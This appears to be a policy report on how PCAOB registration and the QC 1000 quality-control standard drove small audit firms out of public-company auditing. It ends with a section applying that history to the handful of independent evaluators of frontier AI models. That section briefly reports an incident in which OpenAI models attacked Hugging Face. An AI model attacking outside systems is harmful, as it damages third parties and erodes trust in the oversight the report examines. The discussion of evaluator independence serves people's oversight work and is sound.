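Smaller reporting companies are those the SEC allows to disclose less. A SPAC, or special purpose acquisition company, is a shell company that raises money from investors to buy a private business.

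The Big Four's 51% share compares with the 78% that GAO reported in 2003, although the two populations are not identical. *Who Audits Public Companies?* (Jenkins, 2026) reports 926 clients for Deloitte, 799 for EY, 744 for PwC and 639 for KPMG, or 15%, 13%, 12% and 11% of the companies that are not SPACs. The squares of these shares add up to 659, so a concentration index based on the number of clients would probably be well under 1,000. An index based on fees would be far higher, because the Big Four have most of the clients that pay millions.

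The retreat from small clients continues at EY. The firm had 971 clients in the count for 2023 and 869 a year later. Accounting Today's *Big Four lose share of SEC audits* attributed the drop to EY choosing its clients more carefully. EY has since lost another 70 clients.

The Big Four's share of fees is harder to establish. Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026) puts it at 69% in the 2025 fiscal year and says it has stayed near 70% for two decades. GAO calculated 94% for 2006. The two figures must be based on different sets of companies or different ways of counting the audit firms, so they don't show a fall from 94% to 69%. The steady share Ideagen reports is consistent with Bourveau's finding that the share has changed little over time.

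Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026) counts 230 audit firms for 6,286 companies, or about 27 companies per firm. In 2006 GAO counted 434 firms for about 6,900 companies, or 16 per firm. These counts also differ in method, but there are probably far fewer independent auditors than twenty years ago. The number has been fairly steady lately. Audit Analytics' *2024 Who Audits Public Companies Report* (2024) counted 239. The PCAOB's figure of more than 500 smaller firms is higher because it includes firms that only contribute to another firm's audit.

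Small companies can still choose from most of the remaining audit firms. Audit Analytics' *Who Audits Public Companies, by Market Cap* (2021) found 236 firms competing for the 2,119 companies worth less than $75 million, of which the Big Four audited 10.9%. When small firms leave the market now, others of similar size generally take over their clients. Accounting Today's *Bush & Associates, KPMG take top spots for new SEC clients* reported that in 2024 Accell Audit & Compliance closed its public company practice and 13 of its clients went to Astra Audit. Another small firm, Stephano Slack, took on 11 clients after Morison Cogen left.

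Cheap audits are also still available. In Ideagen's *Smaller reporting company, smaller audit bill*, the median fee among smaller reporting companies was $883,740 for those with a Big Four auditor and $117,500 for those with an auditor outside the Big Four and the mid-tier firms. About 15% of these companies paid less than $50,000. Companies with a Big Four auditor tend to be more complicated, so they would not necessarily save the full difference by switching to a smaller firm.

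Companies going public have also moved towards smaller auditors. GAO found that firms outside the Big Four audited 18% of these companies in 2003 and 40% in 2007. In 2025 the Big Four audited only 63 of the 202 companies that went public, though those 63 raised 85% of the money, according to Renaissance Capital's *How the Big Four Accounting Firms Ranked in the 2025 IPO Market* (2026).

Part of the small-company market can be concentrated even without the Big Four. Jenkins reported that WithumSmith+Brown had 51% of SPAC clients, MaloneBailey and CBIZ had 10% each, and no other firm had more than 5%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for SPAC audits, measured by number of clients, is therefore between about 2,800 and 2,950, higher than GAO's figure for the whole audit market in 2006. If Withum stopped auditing SPACs, about half of them would need a new auditor at once.

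### Private companies and nonprofits

The reform also hurt organizations outside the PCAOB's oversight. Besides the steeper fee increases at nonprofits, Duguay and colleagues found that the shortage of accountants led private companies to use attested financial reports (those checked by an outside accountant) 12% less when borrowing from banks.

Unlike a public company, a private company can often do without an audit if its bank will accept other evidence. So the reform also left lenders with fewer audited accounts from private businesses that had no connection to the Enron scandal.

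The small firms' exit from public work probably softened this effect by freeing accountants for private and nonprofit clients. If the firms with at least five large nonprofit clients had all been the same size, the 26% rise in their number would have reduced the index for nonprofit audits by about a fifth. So the exits may have given nonprofits more choice in the long run, after several years of paying more.

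### Does less competition make audits worse?

An auditor with few rivals could do less work without losing clients. Four of the people GAO interviewed, including academics and a former regulator, worried that concentration was already having this effect. One of them said that having only four large firms produced poor audits that harmed investors. But most of the people who commented to GAO on audit quality thought it had improved, and some credited the Act.

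Another argument is that competition itself can harm audits. An auditor with many rivals is easier to replace, so it has more reason to give way in a dispute over the accounts than an auditor with few rivals.

In a competitive market, unusually high profits should attract rivals and shrink. *Profit Persistence in the U.S. Audit Market*, a PCAOB working paper by Kitto and Ciconte, tested this with confidential data on realization rates, the share of its standard charges that an audit firm actually collects. It found that unusually high profits lasted, and that concentration was one of the main reasons. Offices with more persistent profits were also less likely to lose clients.

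But audit quality did not seem to suffer. Where auditors' profits were more persistent, clients had fewer restatements and lower discretionary accruals. Kitto and Ciconte suggest that auditors may use their market power to restrain clients who want to report aggressively.

Causation could also run from audit quality to market power, since an office that does excellent audits may keep its clients and charge them more. Restatements also miss undiscovered errors, though the accruals result is some protection against this. The study is strong evidence against the view that high profits in auditing usually come with careless work, and weaker evidence that more concentration would improve audit quality.

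It also applies mainly to large clients. Ciconte told Going Concern that many companies can't hire anyone outside the Big Four, because serving them takes so much investment in technology and skills. The small firms that left after 2002 weren't protected from losing clients in this way. If one of them refused to approve a client's accounts, the client could look for another auditor among several hundred.

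Recent evidence on audit quality doesn't suggest that concentration has done great harm. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) concludes that quality seems to have reached a historic high, judging by how rarely US public companies have to make material restatements. PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits they reviewed in 2025, compared with 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The Big Four's rate was 26% two years earlier, and such a rapid improvement may partly reflect softer inspections.

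Small audit firms outside the global networks had a deficiency rate of 61% in 2024. These firms work in the most competitive part of the market, but they also have riskier clients and fewer resources, so competition may not be the cause of the deficiencies. Still, a small company that moved from a Big Four auditor to a local one after 2002 may have gotten a wider choice of auditors and a lower fee, but a less thorough audit.

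## Why were firms still giving up registration twenty years later?

Most of the firms that gave up PCAOB registration in 2025 did not need it. The number of registered firms fell from 1,544 to 1,444 over the year, according to Accounting Today's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026), and 863 of those 1,444 did no work that requires registration. They neither audited any issuers or broker-dealers nor played a substantial role in another firm's audit of one. These inactive firms made up 53% of registered firms in the United States and 66% of those abroad.

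A firm plays a substantial role if the lead auditor relies on it for a material part of the audit, or if it does most of the work on a subsidiary that holds at least 20% of the client's assets or revenue. A firm that does less can help with a public company's audit without registering.

### Who is on the register

In the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026), published in June, the regulator's staff sorted the firms registered on 31 March 2025 by the work they had reported:

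| Work reported | US firms | Foreign firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit reports for more than 100 issuers in the past year | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Audit reports for 1 to 100 issuers in the past year | 192 | 215 | 407 |
| None for issuers in the past year, but some work requiring registration in the past seven | 189 | 147 | 336 |
| No work requiring registration in the past seven years | 269 | 465 | 734 |
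| Total | 662 | 827 | 1,489 |

The fourth row lists 734 firms, fewer than the 863 in the annual report, probably because the staff counted a firm as active if it had done any such work in seven years.

Only 419 registered firms, or 28%, had issued an audit report for an issuer in the past year. Of these, 204 were American, fewer than half of the 434 that GAO counted in 2006 using a different method. The size of the register isn't a useful measure of that decline because it counts inactive firms the same as active ones.

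Many of the foreign firms that register without public clients belong to global networks and have only domestic clients. Many of their American counterparts audit private companies. Some firms may register to qualify for work under other laws. For example, an American law of July 2025 requires that a registered firm examine the monthly reports of companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value.

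Registration also helps firms market themselves, as it did in 2004. PCAOB (2024) warned clients and the public that its inspectors have no authority over the work of firms that do not audit issuers or broker-dealers.

In the year to March 2025, 35 of the 734 inactive firms each provided at least 5% of the hours on one or more public company audits. These audits covered 51 issuers, and most of the contributions were below 10% of the hours.

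### Does it matter if inactive firms leave?

In 2025, 88 of the 154 withdrawal requests came from firms that had done no work requiring registration in the past seven years, so no public company lost its auditor when they left. Bourveau and his co-authors found that much the same was true of most firms that left after 2010. The other 66 requests came from firms that had done such work in that period, though some may have lost or given up their last public client long before they withdrew.

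Inactive firms could still become competitors. Of the 778 firms that were inactive in 2020, 62 (8%) led an audit or played a substantial role in one over the next five years. At that rate, about seven of the 88 inactive firms that asked to give up registration in 2025 would have become active by 2030. The actual number is probably smaller, because a firm that hopes to win a public client has a reason to stay registered.

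Research that the PCAOB cites gives some support to both sides. Devin Williams (2025) found that the threat of competition from firms with no publicly traded clients lowered fees and improved audits at firms on the three-year inspection cycle. If so, inactive firms can benefit companies that never hire them. Michael Ettredge, Juan Mao and Mary Stone (2024) found that after firms deregistered, their former issuer clients paid higher fees, but audit quality did not change on average. That result doesn't apply to most of the firms now leaving, because they have no public clients to lose.

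A firm can also leave the market while staying registered. In 2023 several midsized firms, including CliftonLarsonAllen, Eide Bailly and Armanino, pulled back from public company auditing. Under the staff's seven-year method, a firm that audited its last public company that year could count as active until about 2030. The midsized firms were much larger than most of those that left after 2002, but fixed costs can still be a problem for a large firm with few public clients.

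### Why firms said they were withdrawing

A firm that wants to withdraw from registration files a form with a space for its reason. If the firm leaves the space blank, PCAOB staff ask for the reason. Between 2020 and 2025 the PCAOB received 627 requests, and 104 of the firms gave no reason on the form or when staff asked. The PCAOB received 154 requests in 2025, the most in any of those years, and an average of about 95 a year over the previous five.

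Eleven of the 154 cited QC 1000, the new quality control standard. Nine of these were inactive and two had done work requiring registration in the past seven years. The PCAOB's annual report for 2025, as Accounting Today summarised it, gives a broader breakdown:

| Reason for withdrawing | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| No work that required registration | 58% |
| Merger or closure | 12% |
| Increased regulation | 7% |
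| None given | 20% |

The most common reason firms gave explains little about why they withdrew when they did. A firm that last audited a public company in 2012 could have given the same reason on the form in any year since. Something must have prompted it to act in 2025, perhaps a partner's retirement, a reminder about the annual fee or the prospect of a new standard.

Partners who spoke to researchers and reporters in 2003 had some interest in blaming the regulator. Firms filling in a withdrawal form have a reason not to, because the regulator reads the form and can delay the withdrawal while it inspects or investigates the firm. A firm can safely answer that it does no work requiring registration, which is also true if the firm is inactive.

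PCAOB staff acknowledge that they may have undercounted. They searched the stated reasons for words related to QC 1000 and then read the results, so they would miss a firm that had the standard in mind but didn't mention it. Four firms in 2025 complained of the overall cost of complying with PCAOB standards without naming QC 1000. Another 32 gave no reason.

The total number of withdrawal requests gives another estimate of QC 1000's effect. Firms filed about 59 more requests in 2025 than in an average year from 2020 to 2024. If QC 1000 caused all of the extra requests, about five times as many firms left because of it as gave it as a reason. Among inactive firms, requests rose by 26, from 62 in 2024 to 88 in 2025, while the number citing QC 1000 rose by seven.

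But QC 1000 probably did not cause the whole increase. Withdrawals by inactive firms had been rising since 2022, before the Board adopted the standard in May 2024. Requests then slowed sharply, to 26 between January and 12 May 2026, and none cited QC 1000. The firms most worried about the standard may have already withdrawn, or others may have been waiting to see whether the Board would relax it.

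Large audit firms saw QC 1000 as a more important cause of withdrawals. Crowe and the Center for Audit Quality, a group that represents audit firms, wrote to the regulator that some firms had withdrawn because of it. They were asking the PCAOB to amend the standard, so they had reason to stress the departures. Their letters may therefore overstate the effect of QC 1000, though the withdrawal forms probably understate it. A reasonable guess is that the standard pushed out a few dozen firms at most.

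QC 1000 did not obviously discourage new firms from registering, either. Between 2020 and 2025, 452 firms applied, nearly all of which had done no recent work that required registration. Applications peaked in 2024, the year the Board adopted the standard. The pandemic may have reduced applications earlier in the period, so the rise does not show that firms were indifferent to QC 1000, but there is no sign of a general move away from registration.

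### Should inactive firms have to design a quality control system?

Under QC 1000, a firm must set objectives for the quality of its audits, identify each year what might prevent it from meeting them, and decide how to respond. It must also monitor whether its responses work and fix those that don't. An active firm has to run this system, evaluate it every year, and report the result to the PCAOB.

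As adopted in 2024, the standard also required inactive firms to design such a system, though not to operate it. They would have had to assign responsibilities, document the design, and assess each year the risks they would probably face if they took on a public client. PCAOB staff later estimated that 734 firms, about half of all registered firms, would be in this category.

PCAOB (2024) said it had designed the standard for firms of varying size and complexity. It argued that the standard should cover inactive firms because every registered firm should be ready to perform an audit under its rules. It also argued that investors and audit committees could reasonably expect any firm free to seek public clients to have a suitable quality control system in place. Finally, it pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the Board to cover certain topics in its quality control standards for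 "every" registered firm.

Christina Ho, a board member who had once worked at a small audit firm, had supported the proposal in 2022 but voted against the final standard. In her dissent, which the PCAOB published as *Statement on the QC 1000 Adoption*, she gave three main objections to the requirement for inactive firms:

- **The law.** The Act's reference to "every" firm applies to the issuing of audit reports, and inactive firms do not issue any that the PCAOB oversees.
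- **The Board's own account of its powers.** In February 2023 it had told two senators that registered firms must follow its standards only in audits of issuers, brokers and dealers.
- **Competition.** Inactive firms might deregister, and new ones might never apply, which would leave small public companies with fewer auditors and higher fees.

Ho also thought designing a system for imaginary clients was a poor way to prepare for real ones. The Board had considered letting firms wait to design a system until they were about to take on an engagement. It rejected this partly because firms that disliked the cost could withdraw from registration, which Ho paraphrased as "if you don't like it, leave."

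The later figures support her argument about preparation. If 8% of inactive firms become active within five years, as happened after 2020, about 59 of the 734 would use their designs in that time. The other 675 would reassess hypothetical risks every year without using theirs. The 59 would need a working system anyway as soon as they accepted a client. The Board had some reason for concern, because a firm that builds its first system in a hurry may overlook a risk, but the requirement was an expensive way to prevent that.

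Her prediction about competition has less support so far. Eleven inactive firms cited QC 1000 when they asked to withdraw in 2024 and 2025. None had led an audit or played a substantial role in one since the 2019 reporting year, though four had done smaller amounts of work on seven audits of four issuers. Their departure could hardly have raised anyone's audit fees. But the requirement had not yet taken effect, and it might have driven out many more firms once they had to pay for it every year.

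Ho complained that the Board had not properly estimated the costs. The Center for Audit Quality later surveyed nine of its members, which together audit 99.6% of the US stock market by value. They estimated that QC 1000 would cost an average of $18.9 million to set up and $12.1 million to run. The PCAOB doubted these numbers because the firms had used different and undisclosed methods. Even if the numbers are accurate, they are almost no help in estimating the cost to a firm with four partners and no public clients.

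Many inactive firms would have faced a moderate extra cost, because they already had a similar system. PCAOB staff found that 74% of the inactive US firms had undergone AICPA peer review and were still enrolled in the program, so the AICPA's quality management standard probably applied to them. Firms without such a system would have had to build one.

### The Board changes its mind

The PCAOB had planned for QC 1000 to take effect on 15 December 2025. In August of that year, before it gave firms relief, it postponed the standard by 12 months (SEC, 2025).

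On 9 June 2026 the Board proposed to drop the requirement for inactive firms. It now thought investors needed less protection from firms that did no work for public companies or broker-dealers, and that the requirement might impose costs without matching benefits. It also considered letting inactive firms keep only the quality control policies that the registration form already asks about, or design a simpler system that covered the main parts of QC 1000. The Board thought either option could still burden firms without clearly protecting investors.

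The Board also adopted much of Ho's reading of the Act. It argued that the word "every" would not rule out the change, because QC 1000 would still apply to every firm with respect to issuing audit reports. The Board thus conceded that the Act did not mandate the original requirement, but it did not accept Ho's view that the requirement was unlawful.

Changes in the Board's membership may have mattered as much as new evidence in the decision to relax QC 1000. Erica Williams chaired the Board in 2024. By September 2026, neither she nor Ho was among the five members shown meeting to discuss the amendments in *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard* (Cohn, 2026).

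The Board adopted the amendments on 9 September. According to PCAOB (2026), besides freeing inactive firms from QC 1000, they:

- let a firm give certain quality control roles to people outside the firm, or divide a role among several people;
- remove the requirement for the largest firms to have someone from outside assess their quality control;
- let each firm choose the date of its annual evaluation;
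- cut the time that firms must keep quality control records from seven years to five.

The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. The approval did not change the starting date, according to Prickett (2026) in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation comes into force*. The amended QC 1000 is due to take effect on 15 December 2026, and inactive firms will not have to design a quality control system.

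The change is much less help to small firms that still audit public companies. A firm with one issuer client must still design, run and evaluate a complete system. Of the 755 firms that staff classed as active, 30 had a single accountant and another 95 had between two and ten. A sole practitioner may hold all the required roles and can now pay someone outside the firm to take on some of them.

The amendments may therefore keep more firms registered without increasing the number that audit public companies. Firms with a handful of public clients have the most reason to leave once QC 1000 takes effect, because most of the cost of setting up a quality control system is fixed. It is too early to know how many will. Withdrawal requests filed by May 2026 showed no sign of a rush, but firms can wait until their first annual evaluation to find out how much work the standard involves.

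### Removing firms that neither report nor pay

Some firms remain registered only because nobody has removed them. Every registered firm must file an annual report by the end of June and pay a fee by the end of July. In August 2024, 80 firms had done neither for two years in a row, according to the PCAOB's *Constructive Requests to Withdraw from Registration* (2024). PCAOB staff believed these firms included sole practitioners who had died, firms that had closed and small foreign firms that no longer answered messages. None appeared to have issued a recent audit report for an issuer, and only one might have played a substantial role in an audit.

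The PCAOB had no convenient way to remove these firms. It could approve a withdrawal only if the firm asked for one, and otherwise had to bring a disciplinary case to revoke the registration. Both procedures required it to deal with a firm that might no longer exist.

In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule for firms that neither file an annual report nor pay the annual fee for two consecutive years. The rule lets the Board treat this as a request to withdraw from registration. The Board must first send the firm a written notice and give it 60 days to contact the registration staff. If the firm does not respond, the Board may end its registration.

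The SEC approved the rule on 2 January 2025, in its *Order Granting Approval on Constructive Requests To Withdraw From Registration* (2025). Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said such inactive firms should not be able to market themselves as registered with the PCAOB, CFO Dive reported. The rule first applied to the reports and fees due in 2025 and 2026, so the PCAOB could not use it until autumn 2026.

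On 6 November 2026 the PCAOB announced that it had sent 97 firms a notice of delinquency and impending withdrawal, according to its *All Auditor Updates* (2026). The firms had received only a notice, and the PCAOB had announced no removals by 19 November, although O'Bannon (2026), in *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*, called the action the largest mass revocation in the regulator's history. If the notices went out on the day of the announcement, the 60-day period ends around 5 January 2027.

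Calling their possible removal under the new rule "revocation" is also inaccurate. The PCAOB revokes a firm's registration as a punishment, and the firm may not then take part in public company audits at all. A firm removed under the new rule has no disciplinary mark against it, can still do work that falls short of a substantial role, and can apply to register again through the ordinary form.

If none of the 97 firms responds, the register will shrink by nearly as much as it did in all of 2025. Hardly any public companies are likely to need a new auditor as a result, assuming these firms resemble the 80 the PCAOB examined in 2024.

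## What would inspection do to a field with only a few AI evaluators?

Inspection could drive out the only independent specialists who test for some kinds of AI risk. After the small audit firms left, several hundred others remained, and most public companies could still find an auditor. Only about ten independent organisations are well known for testing frontier models, the most capable AI models, and they specialise in different risks. No regulator has yet inspected them the way the PCAOB inspects auditors, so any prediction is inferred from auditing.

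### Who evaluates frontier models?

There is no official list of AI evaluators, but two documents name many of them. People from METR, Transluce, SecureBio, FAR.AI, Humane Intelligence, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about the terms on which outside testers should work inside AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the leading developers. Its 48 authors include staff from two more evaluators, Apollo Research and Epoch AI.

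That makes nine, so ten is a fair round number. Including consultancies would raise the count. Curi (2026) mentions in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that many companies, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients. Some of the nine mainly run benchmarks on models that any customer can use, so fewer than ten evaluators regularly see a developer's unreleased models and internal records.

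Governments also test frontier models. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute exchanges ideas about evaluation with government institutes in Singapore, Canada and France.

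A government evaluator is unlikely to close over the cost of inspection, but it has its own problems with independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the American centre, which now seems to be called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally reporting to a White House office.

### Access and money

Developers largely decide what an outside evaluator sees. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When developers allow more access, they usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator, and they can influence the timing and scope of the work and what the evaluator publishes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm its members' safety claims and add expertise "where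 appropriate".

Signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who assess comparable risks and to be able to publish after a time-limited redaction. They also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers they assess and to accept no payment that depends on their findings.

Evaluations on those terms are hard to fund. METR, a nonprofit, says it takes no funding from frontier developers. But it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Donors cover some of the cost of outside assessment, but Tech Policy Press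 calls this support unpredictable and too small for the field to grow on.

The field is also small enough that personal ties are hard to avoid. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials defend such moves by saying that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating frontier models. They are probably right, which means a strict conflict rule would exclude some well-qualified evaluators.

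### Laws and proposals

Demand for evaluators is growing faster than the rules on who may be one.

| Measure | What it does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six developers each agree to hire an external auditor | By 31 December 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers must have an independent audit every year | Enacted in 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission studies how to license AI auditors | Possible bill in early 2027 |
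| California SB 813 | The state sets up a way to designate independent verification organisations | By 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state | From 1 January 2029 |

The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. It also doesn't define who counts as independent. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but she is right about the gap. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* covers the Illinois and Virginia laws and compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms.

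California has gone furthest in regulating AI evaluators. Under the California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit from 2029 must first register and pay an annual fee. The state can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. These powers resemble the PCAOB's enforcement more than its inspections, because an investigation starts from an alleged violation.

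The companion law, the California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026), covers organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Designated organisations must report to the state every year. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft would have created a commission, including the head of the state's accountancy board, to write standards for AI auditors. Legislators dropped the commission in August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed that change and another clarifying that developers don't have to hire these organisations, but still thought the framework premature.

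That may not last. In November the state published recommendations that would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom had already told agencies to speed up work on both new laws. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). A federal discussion draft from June includes independent verification in its subtitle (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

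Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. One exception covers developers that search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. If inspection drove evaluators out, more developers could use that exception.

Brundage and colleagues propose the body most like the PCAOB, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. Government would give final approval to its standards, much as the SEC approves the PCAOB's. For evaluators too small to cover every risk, they suggest tiered certificates, endorsements for specialities, subcontracting and consortia. Several authors work for organisations that this body would oversee, and according to the paper, not every author endorses every claim.

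Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerages. If such a body did most of the testing itself, independent evaluators might lose work whether or not anyone inspected them.

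### How the two fields differ

| | Small audit firms after 2002 | AI evaluators in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,233 active at some time from 2001 to 2008 | About ten |
| Demand required by law | Every issuer needed an audit | Illinois requires annual audits, but much other evaluation is voluntary |
| Settled standards | Established accounting and auditing standards | Voluntary frameworks and disputed methods |
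| Earlier peer review | About 25 years of it | No comparable system |
| Other clients | Private companies and nonprofits | Governments, insurers and businesses that buy AI |

When an auditor or evaluator leaves the market, what its clients do next depends on whether the law requires its work. A public company whose auditor quit in 2003 had to hire another one. An AI developer that has its models evaluated voluntarily can go without an outside evaluator or rely on its own staff. Where the law requires an evaluation, as in Illinois, the developer has to find a replacement, and if the specialists have left, it may hire a firm with good paperwork and little technical skill.

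An inspector needs standards to inspect against. PCAOB inspectors could ask whether an auditor had gathered enough evidence for its opinion, and the profession broadly agreed on what that meant. AI evaluators have the AEF-1 standard, a set of terms for independent evaluation that METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use, but those terms don't establish whether a test measures what it should. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* calls reliable evaluations notoriously difficult to build. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* says that models are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An inspector might end up checking documentation because everyone agrees on that part. If so, inspection would favour large organisations with compliance staff over small ones with better tests.

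AI evaluators have no past peer reviews, so an inspector would also lack the kind of record the PCAOB had in 2004 for deciding which firms to visit first.

Evaluators' financial reasons for leaving also differ from those of audit firms. An evaluator that takes no money from developers can't use fees from them to cover compliance costs, so its donors have to pay those costs or it has to do fewer evaluations. If compliance takes two full-time staff, that is 2% of an organisation with 100 people and 20% of one with ten. The donors might pay for it, or they might decide their money would do more good elsewhere.

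On the other hand, evaluators may be much less willing to leave than the small audit firms were. Citrin Cooperman could drop its public clients without much harm to the rest of its business, but testing frontier models is a large part of why METR and Apollo Research exist. That is also a reason to worry more about each exit. Many of the auditors who left kept auditing other clients, whereas evaluators who give up may well go to work for AI developers, where their testing would still be useful but no longer independent.

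### Losing half of ten

A market of 1,233 small audit firms still has more than 600 after half of them leave, but a field of ten AI evaluators would have only five. If the evaluators had equal market shares before and after the exits, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise from 1,000 to 2,000, past the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

In a field of five AI evaluators, fewer than five would be available to any one developer. Two might have ties to the developer that a conflict rule would forbid, such as other business with it or a lead investigator who recently worked there. One of the remaining three may know nothing about the risk in question.

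Specialisation makes the problem worse. Suppose the ten evaluators cover five kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with two evaluators for each. If five of them leave at random, there are 252 possible combinations of leavers. Every risk keeps an evaluator in only 32 of these, where exactly one leaves from each pair. So there is an 87% chance that at least one kind of risk ends up with no evaluator. This is a stress test, since real evaluators overlap more than this and nothing in the evidence on auditing implies that half of them would leave. But even two exits could leave a risk without an evaluator, if those two were the only ones covering it.

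New evaluators could fill gaps, as new audit firms did after 2002. The most likely entrants are accounting and cybersecurity firms, which already have quality control systems. According to Desai, the AICPA has joined the AI Underwriting Company to offer an examination of a company's controls together with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. California's law also exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of the reporting and independence rules for AI auditors, presumably because the accountancy board already regulates them. A specialist group of ten people would have to follow all of those rules.

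Desai thinks AI assurance needs both people who understand how models behave and people who know how to examine controls. If inspection mostly drove out the technical specialists, the number of evaluators might hold steady while the field lost the skill it most needed.

The inspectors would also need that skill. The PCAOB could recruit experienced inspectors from a large profession, but AI evaluation has only a few firms. If the ten evaluators employed 200 people in total, a figure chosen only for illustration, an inspectorate that hired 15 of those people would take 7.5% of the field's staff before inspections began.

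### Is a weak evaluator better than none?

The argument for accepting exits is that a weak evaluator can give false assurance. In an invented example, 20 of 100 models have a dangerous flaw, and evaluators never raise false alarms. A careful evaluator finds 16 of the flaws and passes 84 models, of which 4 (about 5%) are dangerous. A weak evaluator finds only 4 and passes 96 models, of which 16 (about 17%) are dangerous. A clean report from the weak evaluator therefore lowers a model's risk only from 20% to about 17%, but someone who can't tell the two evaluators apart may treat the risk as 5% and take fewer precautions.

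The law can make this worse by attaching benefits to a clean report. An early version of SB 813 would have presumed, in lawsuits over injury or property damage, that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. That version did not become law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

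Developers also choose their own evaluators, and a developer that wants an easy report will look for a lenient one. In auditing, a single lax firm such as Terry L. Johnson CPA, which had penny stock clients, could do only limited damage. But six developers signed the White House accord, and one lenient evaluator could plausibly work for all of them. Removing that evaluator would do far more good than removing any one small audit firm.

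Exits still have a downside when nobody takes over the work. If a careful evaluator replaces the weak one in the example, it finds 12 more flaws. If nobody replaces it, the 4 flaws that the weak evaluator would have found go unnoticed as well. Whether that is worse than keeping the weak evaluator depends on how much false comfort its reports were giving. It would be safer for a regulator to limit what a weak evaluator's reports can be used for, at least until a better evaluator is ready to replace it.

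A regulator also couldn't assume that the evaluators that left were the weak ones. Researchers with data on hundreds of audit firms still disagree about whether the firms that left did worse audits. If five evaluators left and five stayed, nobody could settle the question statistically.

### Ways to keep capable small evaluators

Audit firms with fewer than a certain number of clients get lighter inspection. The same rule would not work for AI evaluators, because there are so few frontier developers that every evaluator would fall below the threshold. A threshold based on staff size could be dangerous, because a group of ten people may be the only outsiders to test a model that millions use. Small audit firms, by contrast, mostly checked small companies, so a bad audit put limited sums at risk.

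It would make more sense for the level of inspection to depend on what the evaluation is used for. An evaluator could face full inspection when its report helps a developer meet a legal duty, and a light check when it publishes research on models that anyone can use. This would protect research groups and newcomers. The tiered certificates that Brundage and colleagues propose could work this way. Developers might advertise lightly checked work as fully inspected, so each report would have to state plainly what kind of evaluation it was.

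Phased entry would give evaluators time to prepare, but that may not be enough, since most of the small audit firms left before any inspector could have visited them. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its inspection manual early and making the first visits trial runs without penalties. It could also let an evaluator put off building a full quality control system until it accepts work that the law requires, much as the PCAOB exempted inactive firms from QC 1000. During the transition, though, a weak evaluator could call itself registered and look officially approved, as audit firms with no public clients can.

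Giving evaluators time to fix problems in private would protect them from losing donors or clients over faults they could correct. The PCAOB allows audit firms 12 months, which would be far too long for AI. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. Perhaps 60 days would be more reasonable for weaknesses in an evaluator's procedures. If inspectors find that a published conclusion is wrong, they should tell the developer and the readers at once. The PCAOB also leaves clients' names out of its inspection reports, but this would hardly work with six developers, since readers could often guess which one a report described.

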